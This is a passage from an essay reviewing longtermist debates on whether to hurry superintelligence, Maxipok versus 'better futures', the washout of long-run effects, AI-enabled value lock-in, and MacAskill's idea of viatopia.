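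Concern for parents may roughly balance concern for children, but not a wish for humanity to continue. Another participant tested how much that wish would matter by rerunning the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk and safety improving by 10% a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. These people could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table grew to at least four years. So a fairly modest concern for posterity is enough to remove the case for haste, even for people who put themselves first.

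In the model, a 20% chance that everyone dies is also as bad as the certain death of a fifth of humanity, because living people lose the same number of expected years either way. But if a fifth of humanity died, the survivors could rebuild, as in Parfit's comparison, so anyone who cares at all about what comes after will think the risk of extinction is worse.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where the discussion took place, went further and compared the paper's perspective to that of a person willing to kill anyone to stay alive. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. The calculation doesn't seem to support such gambles, because with 1,400 years at stake the chance of success has to be at least 3%, and no earlier generation had anything close to that. Habryka made a better and more basic point that most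 people would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe even if everyone alive stayed happy. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations. That is true, but a society can spend less on future people and still care whether there will be any.

### Whether the argument invites misuse

The mathematician Olle Häggström has long regarded Bostrom as a major influence on his views about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, however, he accuses Bostrom of making a bold case for rushing and leaving himself a way to disown it. If critics call the conclusion reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral perspective implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to study first, especially if superintelligence might arrive before they get to the rest. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept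 even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he faults Bostrom's paper for never mentioning their consent. He worries most about how policymakers and the heads of AI companies will use the paper.

Bostrom says that the paper's analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. When forum critics warned that the paper could be misquoted, he conceded that people might well misuse it, as they had his other work, and said he had no special talent for staying on message. He also pointed out that his earlier papers, which gave enormous weight to future generations, were even further from how governments make decisions. Philosophers often work out the consequences of a view they don't fully accept, which he thinks is usually healthy.

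Häggström's complaint is a fair criticism of the paper's presentation, though it doesn't show that any of the calculations are wrong. The paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is so only if future generations don't count. The slogan is also easy to misuse, because companies already have commercial reasons to be swift, and competition makes it hard for them to be slow. In the five-year scenario, a company that raced to AGI and then skipped the pause would launch at a 20% risk instead of 10.5%.

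## Whether avoiding catastrophe is enough for a good future

In most of Bostrom's models, superintelligence either kills everyone or gives people very long lives at least as good as the ones they have now. But humanity could survive superintelligence and still end up with a future far worse than it might have had. MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse think that this is the likely result, and that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter as much as survival itself.

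### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" is how good we should expect the future to be if we do avoid it, as a percentage of the best future we could feasibly achieve.

Suppose the chance of surviving is 80%, and flourishing, the expected value of the future if we survive, is 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The overall expected value is then 8%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Even raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

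MacAskill says these inputs are close to his own views, but they are illustrative, and other inputs would change the ratio greatly. If *S* is the chance of surviving and *F* is flourishing, perfect safety adds (1 − *S*) × *F* and perfect quality adds *S* × (1 − *F*). The first four rows of the table use Forethought's inputs. The last two assume that catastrophe is likely, or that surviving futures are usually excellent.

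| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect safety | Gain from perfect quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98 | 9,801 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 10% | 7 | 27 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 | 8 | 0.4 |

Perfecting the quality of surviving futures is worth more than guaranteeing survival whenever the probability of survival, *S*, is greater than *F*, the value of a surviving future as a share of the best possible one. If *F* is 10%, this holds even for someone who expects a catastrophe with 70% probability, because *S* is then 30%. So the argument depends mainly on whether surviving futures would fall that far short of the best.

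Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) adds that the worlds most in need of saving may be the least worth saving. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a flourishing of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a flourishing of 1%. The averages are still 20% and 10%. But if a safety program turns out to have prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that it did so in a badly run world. The future it saved then has an expected quality of only 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe was worth about a fifth of what the averages suggest. (There could be an opposite effect with AI. If a little computing power goes a very long way, both the danger of a takeover and the potential value of the future are greater.)

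### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that people are unlikely to reach a future even half as good as the best feasible one unless they deliberately aim for it. They note that since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies that practiced slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and that these wrongs were often not obvious even to the victims. Many moral outlooks also condemn the present world. People concerned about animals point to the tens of billions living in misery on farms each year, and opponents of abortion point to the more than 70 million abortions. These critics can't all be right, but it would be surprising if our descendants were the first people to avoid grave moral mistakes.

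Wealth and freedom might not prevent such mistakes. The citizens of the common-sense utopia described earlier, with its hundred billion free and happy people, might treat digital minds as property. If they let those minds vote instead, a fast-growing digital population might soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important in some way. Or people might fill the galaxy with minds that feel constant bliss but have no knowledge or friendships. That future would be superb if only conscious experience matters. If other things matter too, it would be nearly worthless, yet nobody would complain because its inhabitants would be content.

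Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model treats the value of the future as a product of independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. One serious flaw is therefore enough to ruin an otherwise excellent world, much as severe depression can ruin a life in which everything else is going well. Suppose there are five factors, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future scores only 0.03. A future in the top one in a thousand scores 0.48, about fifteen times the average.

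This result depends entirely on multiplying the factors. If the value of a future were the average of the five factors instead of their product, a typical future would score 0.5 and a one-in-a-thousand future about 0.87, so most of the achievable value would be easy to get. The model explains how a good future could be a narrow target, but it gives little evidence that it is one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine which moral theories would be easy to satisfy, and find very few. The total view is extremely demanding. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a paradise filling the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible. Satisfying the view would also require putting the other galaxies to whatever use produces the most wellbeing.

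Putting a limit on value doesn't necessarily make a good future easier to achieve. Theories that do so can behave like the total view in a large universe, and some of them apply separate limits to good and bad things. If a utopia around a single star is enough to get at least halfway to the upper limit, an equally large hell around a single star does comparable damage. A civilization spread across all the reachable stars would then be less than half as good as possible if it put one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use.

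A theory that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is much easier to satisfy, but it has an implication that is hard to believe. If a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced a million galaxies of happiness, the future would be no better than extinction. Adding one happy solar system would then make it one of the best possible futures.

### Whether a common-sense utopia would be good enough

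Many people would be delighted with the common-sense utopia and see no need for more. This objection is serious because of how Moorhouse and MacAskill define their percentages. They count a future as less than half as good as the best if we should prefer a coin toss between the best future and extinction to having the lesser future for certain. Hardly anyone would choose the coin toss if the alternative were a hundred billion wonderful lives.

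In the online debate *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill imagined choosing between a common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. On the total view, the gamble has twice the expected value, but he thought taking it would be problematic. He also said that theories that give diminishing weight to extra value have severe problems, and that he had no positive view he was excited about. Another participant, Lukas Gloor, pointed out that few people alive today have goals that require vast resources, so a common-sense utopia would give most people and their loved ones most of what they want.

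Someone who agrees with Gloor should put flourishing well above 10% if they expect humanity to reach such a utopia. Survival then regains much of its priority. Gloor's objection implies that many more futures count as good, but avoiding extinction doesn't guarantee even a common-sense utopia. People could survive under a permanent dictatorship, or in a rich society that runs on the labor of miserable digital minds.

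A low percentage can also make a future sound worse than it would be. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader suspected that the future would be roughly neutral in value. Moorhouse replied that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one might still be wildly better than the present, with joy, freedom and discovery.

### Whether people would find the target anyway

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks whether future people might reach the best future because they aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal make an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. With superintelligent advisers, perhaps most future people would similarly work out what is right and do it.

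Present agreement about values is weak evidence that avoiding catastrophe is enough for a good future. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal. Once technology had supplied them, someone who cared only about pleasure and someone who cared about getting what they wanted would start to pursue different things. Similarly, two people who set off from the same place will still be close together after ten meters, whichever way they walk, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

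Past moral progress isn't much better evidence. Oppressed people often won their rights by protesting and organizing, which chickens can't do. Engineers could design digital minds that never complained, even if their servitude was wrong.

If there are objective moral truths, they might be so alien that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them, or people might avoid learning them in the first place. If there are no such truths, people who begin with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two utilitarians who cared only about pleasure could disagree about which experiences were best, and so about what to do with nearly every galaxy.

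Abundance might help, because people who can buy everything they want for themselves may spend the rest on moral causes. But today's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what Forethought estimates they could earn from their investments. And very rich people with no further needs might still want a galaxy full of temples or statues of themselves.

Trade looks more promising. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority held the total view, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority everything else. Each group would get nearly all of what it wanted. Trade would help much less if two groups both wanted as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes, and it wouldn't help people whom a dictator had left with nothing to trade.

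Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. Someone indifferent to the suffering of digital minds could threaten to torture them unless more compassionate people handed over their resources. If people carried out even a small proportion of such threats, the future could lose most of its value or become worse than extinction.

Forethought recounts that MacAskill used to put the chance of flourishing below 1%. Some of these arguments moved him closer to 10%, and further analysis brought him down to between 5% and 10%. If the chance of surviving is 80%, raising the chance of flourishing from 1% to 10% cuts the ratio between the two gains from 396 to 36. Such a big revision by someone who has studied the question for years suggests that nobody should rely heavily on any particular figure.

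### The case against Maxipok

Following Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe can lead to bad choices if surviving futures differ greatly in value. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi name the two parts of the sum introduced at the start. An action's existential impact, (P₁ − P₀) × K₀, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. Its trajectory impact, P₁ × (K₁ − K₀), is the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

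Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though its existential impact of 0.01 × K₀ and its trajectory impact of −0.05 × K₀ together make the future worse by 4% of K₀ in expectation.

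Whether such a government is worth having depends on the size of the risk. If the risk were 10%, a government that removed all of it would be worth having despite the same drawbacks. The example does not rule out drastic safety measures, but it shows that their side effects can outweigh the safety they bring.

Maxipok would still be a reliable guide if nearly every future were either close to worthless or close to the best, an assumption called Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi consider three defenses of it.

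One view is that avoiding catastrophe is enough because any civilization above some moral threshold will keep improving until it is close to ideal. But an immortal dictator who ruled the world might learn what is good and not care, or make sure that he never heard an argument that could change his mind. The value of his world could end up almost anywhere between the worst and the best.

Another defense assumes that there is a limit to how good a future can be, and that it is low enough for most surviving civilizations to get close to it. The limit would also have to be high enough that the present world isn't already near it. If suffering has no such limit, bad futures could still vary enormously, and making some of them less bad could be the most valuable thing to do.

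The remaining defense holds that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other likely use, say by a factor of a thousand. A future devoted to it would be superb, and every other future close to worthless by comparison. The evidence is mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our perceptions of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly. Most of us would also hesitate to trade ten years as good as the best moments of our lives for three days of the greatest possible bliss followed by years of feeling nothing good or bad. The three days would be worth more if that bliss were more than about 1,200 times as good.

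MacAskill and Assadi leave this question open. Even if the best use of space is a thousand times better, different groups might control different parts of space, and only some of them might choose that use. The total value would then depend on the share of space that those groups controlled, which could be any fraction. A defender of Dichotomy might answer that the differences between many groups would average out, so nobody could do much to change the total. That is plausible for millions of independent colonies, but if a few governments or companies divided up space, a small change in who they were or what they valued could affect a large part of the future.

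### What can be said for the rule

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. A permanent dictatorship or a lasting moral error would qualify if it destroyed 95% of the future's value. If most events that could permanently worsen the future are that severe, following Maxipok means trying to prevent them.

The online essay *Beyond Maxipok* defends a view close to this one. It expects futures to cluster because a great future requires too many correct decisions for anyone to make them all by luck. A society that reasons well enough to get most of them right will probably get nearly all of them right. Most other stable arrangements would stop people from reconsidering their mistakes. The essay therefore adds to Maxipok a second goal of helping the world reach "good reflective governance", meaning institutions able to reason their way towards a great future.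 It also warns against committing to any version of these institutions yet, because we don't understand what they need.

The reply from severe lock-in is partly a dispute about how large a permanent loss must be to count as an existential catastrophe. On MacAskill's numbers, the average surviving future loses 90% of its potential. If a permanent loss of 90% is drastic, many of the futures he counts as surviving are existential catastrophes, and improving flourishing is largely a way of preventing them. But the 5% loss under the world government isn't drastic by any ordinary standard, and Maxipok still gives no weight to preventing it.

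Defenders of Bostrom's rule can also say that MacAskill and Assadi criticize a stricter one. Bostrom offered a rule of thumb and said that the idea of existential risk would be less useful if futures varied continuously in value. MacAskill and Assadi examine a precise principle about the most important decisions. It implies, for example, that any action achieving 90% of the greatest possible overall impact must also achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. One counterexample refutes such a principle, but a rule of thumb only has to work better in practice than the alternatives.

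The proposed replacement for Maxipok is to avoid harmful lock-ins and improve any that happen. It covers more of what matters but is harder to apply, especially for people who disagree about values. Rival governments might agree not to build a weapon that could kill everyone, but they are much less likely to agree on which institutions should become permanent. Maxipok therefore seems a better basis for international agreements than for a charitable foundation's grant decisions, where there is time to consider the quality of the future as well as survival.

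### Whether anyone can improve the future's quality

MacAskill considers tractability, or how much good extra work would do, the strongest objection to giving the quality of the future the same priority as survival. A company can fund alignment research and a country can stockpile protective equipment without waiting for others to act. But deciding what rights digital minds should have or who should own other star systems would probably take new laws and perhaps international agreement. Many people would also oppose rights for AI because they benefit from its work.

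There may also be little time. AI safety research took years to build up, and Forethought thinks that work in the most neglected areas looks better if AGI is at least three years away. As of late 2026, that condition may not hold. But work on AI takeover looked hopeless a decade ago, when interested people had almost nowhere to work or donate, and dozens of organizations now work on it.

Forethought guesses that the failure to flourish is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving. It also guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two differences roughly cancel out. Taken literally, the estimates imply that working on flourishing is about 100 times as important as working on survival. Forethought concludes only that it is at least comparably important, which is sensible given how uncertain each factor is.

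In Tremlett's debate, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen worried that changes in values, unlike extinction, may fade unless something locks them in. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, offered what he called a cynical and oversimplified view, that attempts to change the long-run future are long-term power grabs by people with particular values. The warning is fair, because anyone who thinks that nearly all value depends on the correct morality has a strong motive to impose their own. Forethought argues against seeking power, because if people never converge on the same values, even a hundredfold increase in one person's influence would secure only a tiny fraction of the future, and if they do converge, there are better ways to help.

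A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* objected more constructively that if the best futures are as hard to reach as Moorhouse thinks, people who aim for them will probably miss. The reader suggested that it might be wiser to look for reliable improvements on the present, even if they never lead to anything near the best. This advice is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to know what the best future is. MacAskill's goal is fairly similar. He rejects commitment to any particular utopia and wants society to reach viatopia, a state from which it can find its way to a near-best future.

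### If survival brings vast suffering

Forethought assumes in its model that flourishing is positive. If surviving futures were bad on average, making survival more likely would make things worse. Risks of astronomical amounts of suffering, or s-risks, are the main reason to take this possibility seriously. Victims might include digital minds that their owners treat as tools, or minds that someone creates and torments to carry out a threat. Moorhouse says he and MacAskill set such futures aside to keep their argument focused, and that they consider them neither unimportant nor very unlikely.

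Beings who can end their own lives would rarely go on living in constant misery, which is one reason for hope. But the makers of a digital mind could prevent it from ending its life, and anyone who wanted to use its suffering as a threat would need to do so.

The case for survival then depends on how likely these futures are and how much weight suffering should get. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100 points, and a surviving civilization has a 99% chance of a future worth 10 points and a 1% chance of a hell whose suffering is as intense as the best feasible future is good. If suffering counts the same as happiness, the hell is worth −100 points and survival is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count for four to ten times as much as happiness. Survival is then worth 5.9 points at four times the weight and −0.1 points at ten times.

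On expected value alone, that last figure would remove the case for preventing a pandemic that painlessly ended all intelligent life. Killing people would still be wrong on most moral theories, and living people would still have every reason to protect themselves. The case for preventing an AI takeover might be unaffected, because a takeover wouldn't leave the universe empty. If a misaligned AI had a 2% chance of creating the same hell and would otherwise produce nothing of value, its future would have an expected value of −20 points. Preventing the takeover would then be worth almost 20 points, even though the expected value of the future under human control was slightly negative.

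Under maxipok, an empty universe and a universe full of torment are the same kind of failure, so turning the worst future into a much milder catastrophe doesn't improve the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Yet in the example, if suffering counts ten times as much, halving the 1% chance of hell would make survival worth about 5 points again. Optimists would also welcome that change, though for them it would add only about half a point.

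MacAskill nevertheless suspects, though he is far from certain, that work on achieving better futures is generally a higher priority than work on s-risks. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create terrible ones, and he notes that some specialists in s-risks have concluded that they are clueless about how to reduce them. Preventing threats may be an exception. Forethought finds that carrying out threats would ruin the future on most of the moral theories it considers, and it recommends trying hard to prevent them, even at considerable sacrifice. It acknowledges that it hasn't studied the problem in depth. Few people have published on it, partly because writing about threats might give someone the idea of making them.

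## Whether choices made during the AI transition would last

Anyone who hopes to improve the far future other than by preventing extinction has to answer Mogensen's worry that the effects of such changes fade. A good law or wiser values adopted in 2030 may have no effect by the year 3000. If extinction is the only lasting change that people can make or prevent, those who care about the far future should concentrate on preventing it, no matter how much the futures in which humanity survives differ in quality.

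### How quickly effects fade

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* quantifies this doubt. If an act puts the world into a better state than it would otherwise have been in, two kinds of later event can end the act's benefit. One kind ends the better state, as when a new government repeals a constitution. The other would have brought about that state even without the act, as when a country that had rejected the constitution would have adopted it in the next century.

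If events that would cancel an act's effect occur at a yearly rate *c*, the chance that the effect lasts *t* years is e^(−*ct*). At a rate of one in 10,000 per year, an effect has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 100,000. If humanity stays on Earth, and the act raises the probability of a state worth *v* a year by *p*, its benefit is roughly *p* × *v* ÷ *c*, so making cancellation ten times rarer makes the act ten times as valuable. If humanity spreads through space, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so later years count for far more, and making cancellation ten times rarer can make the act 10,000 times as valuable.

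Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on global health, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. He deliberately chooses pessimistic figures, assuming that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. The $1 million would provide a proportional share of that increase, about two parts in 100 trillion. The table shows the far-future benefit as a multiple of the benefit from global health.

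| Yearly rate of cancellation | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |

Spending on existential risk reduction does more good than spending on global health if the annual rate is below about 1 in 7,400 with space settlement, or 1 in 83 million without it. The second threshold is very demanding, but it depends on the pessimistic inputs. If the $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion, and Earth's future civilization produced a hundred times as much wellbeing as today's, a rate of 0.6% a year would be low enough.

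Political reform does worse in the model. Tarsney expects that later generations could more easily undo a change in institutions or values, or make the change themselves, than reverse extinction. If the cancellation rate is 1 in 10,000 for a reform and 1 in 100,000 for survival, the reform is worth about a ten-thousandth as much in the space-settlement model, other things being equal. A defender of such reforms therefore has to explain how their effects could be almost as hard to cancel as extinction.

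### What advanced AI could make permanent

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that choices made during the AI transition could last because advanced AI could remove the usual causes of change. In the past, rulers died, children grew up with different values from their parents, and institutions drifted from their founders' aims. New inventions and foreign armies also disrupted plans. Even if the transition is unpredictable while it is happening, it could still settle into one lasting outcome.

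A world government that wanted a constitution to last forever could train an AGI whose goal was to enforce it, build police and military robots that obeyed the AGI, and store copies of the AGI in many places. As newer AIs learned and changed, the government could reload the original AGI to check that they still had the same goals, as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he had meant. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify how the other's robots worked.

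This plan requires much more reliable alignment than anyone has achieved. Reloading the original AI also shows only whether later AIs agree with it. If the original misunderstood the constitution, its copies would share the mistake. The result might last a very long time without being what the founders wanted, which would be of little use to people trying to improve the future.

Software could preserve values as well as rules. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, Forethought suggests, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator might design citizens who sincerely loved the regime, and would then not need to spy on them. Even in a free society, people might design every new mind to share the moral views of the day, and so lose the fresh thinking that new generations bring. Karnofsky adds in *Weak point in "most important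 century"* that digital societies could keep several copies of anything important and use them to reverse accidental changes, though whoever controlled the copies could still change them deliberately.

The life-extending treatments that make an early launch of superintelligence attractive to people who are old or ill might also let a human dictator stay in power for centuries. A coup or an accident could still end the dictator's rule, and MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reconsider or step down. But someone who never has to face criticism has little reason to do either. People who seize absolute power are also more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, so in this case it seems fairly predictable that the lasting effect would be bad.

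Early claims on space could last even without an immortal ruler. An attacker would have to cross light-years to reach a star system, while the defenders could surround it with protective dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If defense stays easier than attack, whoever first holds a star can keep it. But castles and trenches also favored defenders until somebody invented a way past them, so these claims would be secure only if no such invention were possible. Giving stars to whoever arrives first would favor the strongest power at the time, and auctioning them would favor the richest. How to divide them could become an urgent question soon after an intelligence explosion, because a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

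Karnofsky thinks competition is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. A ruler with complete control at home can still lose a war. Competition might end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained such a lead that it had no rivals left, or if the great powers divided up the galaxy by treaty. Otherwise it could go on indefinitely, though Karnofsky notes that even this might have a predictable result, a galaxy full of the most aggressive and hardest-working minds. The economist Robin Hanson is more skeptical of lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he doubts that any power could keep its values stable and impose them everywhere unless one AI improved itself extraordinarily fast, and he expects competition from aliens in about a billion years anyway. His doubt about a single dominant power is a serious objection, but competition from aliens matters less, because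 in Tarsney's model effects that last only a million years can outweigh everything in the near term.

### How temporary power could become permanent

A regime could take power before any of these technologies exists. A government that is secure for ten years could use them to make itself secure for the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period. If they can halve that chance each period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance stays at 10% per period, they will eventually lose power, but because each period is twice as long as the last, they still have a 48% chance of ruling for at least 1,270 years.

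Rulers have always tried to use power to become more secure, but most regimes have eventually fallen. MacAskill's argument depends on the danger continuing to shrink, which AI makes more plausible but doesn't guarantee. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgment rather than a calculation from the mechanisms.

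### Extinction, takeover and political change

Extinction seems uniquely permanent because it leaves nobody to reverse it. But others might replace us. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilization eventually. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling this part of the universe. With both probabilities at 50%, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements would be as good as we are on average, preventing extinction is therefore worth about 75% less than it first appears. (Replacement would be slow. Tarsney assumes that it happens at a rate of at most one in a million per year.)

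An AI takeover would probably leave a civilization in place, run by AI. Preventing a takeover therefore changes who controls the future, and perhaps how good it is, but not whether civilization survives. People who believe that nobody can predictably improve the quality of future civilizations have no long-run reason to prevent a takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that they should aim to maximize the chance that some civilization descended from ours survives, and AI successors would meet that aim. Someone who expects an AI civilization to be worse has already accepted that a choice made now can have a lasting and predictable effect on quality. They cannot easily rule out in advance that the choice between democracy and dictatorship could have such an effect too.

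A reform is also more likely to last if superintelligence is near, because it only has to survive until something locks it in. Suppose people have a 2% chance of undoing a reform each year. If a lock-in that would preserve it is ten years away, the reform has an 82% chance of lasting until then. If the lock-in is a century away, the chance is 13%. Even if such a lock-in has only a one in ten chance of ever happening, the reform with ten years to wait has about an 8% chance of becoming permanent. Without lock-in, its chance of lasting even a thousand years would be about one in 600 million. So the prospect of lock-in could reduce the advantage of preventing extinction from an enormous factor to about twelve, which a big enough difference in quality could outweigh.

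Knowing that a choice would have permanent effects doesn't help us choose unless we can also tell which effects would be better. Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that we can't be justified in believing that anything we do now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion years from now. He applies this even to preventing nuclear war and human extinction. MacAskill's example of a lasting difference is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence. Many people have strong views about which would be better, but it takes great confidence to extend those views over a million years. Tarsney suggests caring about thousands or millions of years instead of billions, but even that shorter forecast would be difficult.

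### Viatopia

MacAskill's concept of viatopia is meant for people who could soon make one future permanent but don't yet know which is best. The name combines the Latin for "by way of" and the Greek for "place". In a January 2026 essay for Forethought, he compares viatopia to the higher ground that lost travelers climb to see where they are.

A utopian approach is to decide what the ideal society is and try to build it. MacAskill rejects this because past utopias, beginning with Plato's *Republic*, now look dreadful, and ours would probably look the same to wiser descendants. Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering" instead fixes the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill likes much about that approach but thinks that superintelligence will bring too many huge problems at once, and that people can't decide which to tackle first without some idea of where they are going. He and Ord earlier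 proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a flourishing society would be. This is one possible form of viatopia, and another is Robert Nozick's world of many communities that people are free to leave. MacAskill (2026) adds in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that superintelligence could think so much so quickly that the reflection might not need to be long.

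His provisional list begins with things that help a society whatever its aims: wealth, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. He then adds conditions for choosing well. Many futures should remain possible. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win over time. Decisions should help people achieve what they value, and the arrangement should be hard to overturn.

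MacAskill also defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. This is a high standard, because MacAskill thinks surviving futures will probably achieve less than a tenth of what is possible. But a society with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of painless extinction would also qualify, despite its high catastrophic risk. The list of conditions is therefore a better guide than the definition.

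### Whether society could stay there

Some of the conditions conflict. Widespread surveillance might stop terrorists from making bioweapons, but it would also help a government suppress its opponents. The strong world government described earlier has the same problem. Making viatopia hard to overturn would itself be a kind of lock-in, and someone would have to decide which parts of it later generations could change. Keeping many futures possible also keeps bad ones possible, so it helps only if later decision-makers choose better than we would.

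It isn't clear who would maintain such a society. David Mathers, commenting on MacAskill's essay, noticed that the list doesn't mention concentrations of power or wealth. Karnofsky points out that an open society is always at risk of closing, and that a few years under rulers who want lock-in could be enough to close it for good. If the chance of permanent closure is 1% per decade, an open society has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, which favors a short reflection over a long one.

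Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most people lack the ability or the philosophical training to reflect well on their values. He fears that AI won't help enough and may make matters worse. The problem is more serious if the period of reflection is short, because people would have to rely heavily on AI advisers whose moral reasoning they couldn't check.

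Mathers also asked why anyone should be better at describing viatopia than utopia. MacAskill could reply that it is easier to see that war and ignorance are obstacles than to describe a perfect society. That reply works for viatopia's general conditions but not for its institutions. A reader called Simon proposed competitive markets with taxes on harmful side effects. Ord answered that an efficient market can still leave one person rich and billions in misery, and Simon agreed that redistribution would be essential.

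Tristan Katz thought that talk of a positive vision might distract people from the need to delay superintelligence until it is safe. But MacAskill himself lists slowing the intelligence explosion among the ways to keep options open.

### A temporary ban on claiming other stars

Simon also asked when viatopia would recommend something that piecemeal reform wouldn't. Claims on space are a good example. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests an explicitly temporary ban on acquiring resources in space, and treaties that governments would have to reauthorize. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill offers his proposals only as possibilities and says he hasn't vetted them deeply.

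Suppose governments are considering a twenty-year ban on claims beyond the solar system. A utopian would want to settle the right division of space permanently now. A piecemeal reformer would probably leave the issue alone because nobody can yet reach another star, but by the time it became urgent, the leading power might already have launched its probes. Someone aiming for viatopia would support the ban because it gives people time to think before a division becomes permanent.

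Losing twenty years would hardly matter in a billion-year future, but the added existential risk might. If that risk is 20% per century and settlements around other stars would end it, waiting twenty more years adds about a 4% chance of catastrophe. To justify that risk, the ban would have to make the future about 5% better if humanity survives. Dividing the galaxy more wisely might well do so, especially if one dictator would otherwise take everything. The added risk would be smaller if, as Tarsney suspects, settling space gives little protection against superintelligence or engineered pathogens.

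The ban's value would depend heavily on what happened after twenty years. If it lapsed unless every government agreed to renew it, the country with the best spacecraft could wait it out. If it continued until every government agreed to replace it, any one of them could make it permanent. A majority vote would avoid both vetoes, but a country that lost the vote could launch probes that nobody could call back. Someone would therefore have to monitor launches throughout the solar system and be able to stop them, and governments would need a way to take that power back when the ban ended.

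## Whether a future run by AI minds would be a loss

Computers can survive long journeys through space more easily than human bodies can, so AI minds may be the ones to inhabit other star systems. They might also come to run Earth. Under Bostrom's definition, it would not be an existential catastrophe for AI minds to succeed humans, provided that their civilization is good enough.

A lot depends on what the AIs would be like. They might build cities and prove theorems but have no experiences, so nobody would enjoy any of it. They might have wonderful lives devoted to things that mean nothing to us. Or they might carry on human values, reading our novels and continuing our arguments about justice. Someone could consider the unconscious civilization a catastrophe and the humanlike one a triumph, and be undecided about the happy one with alien values.

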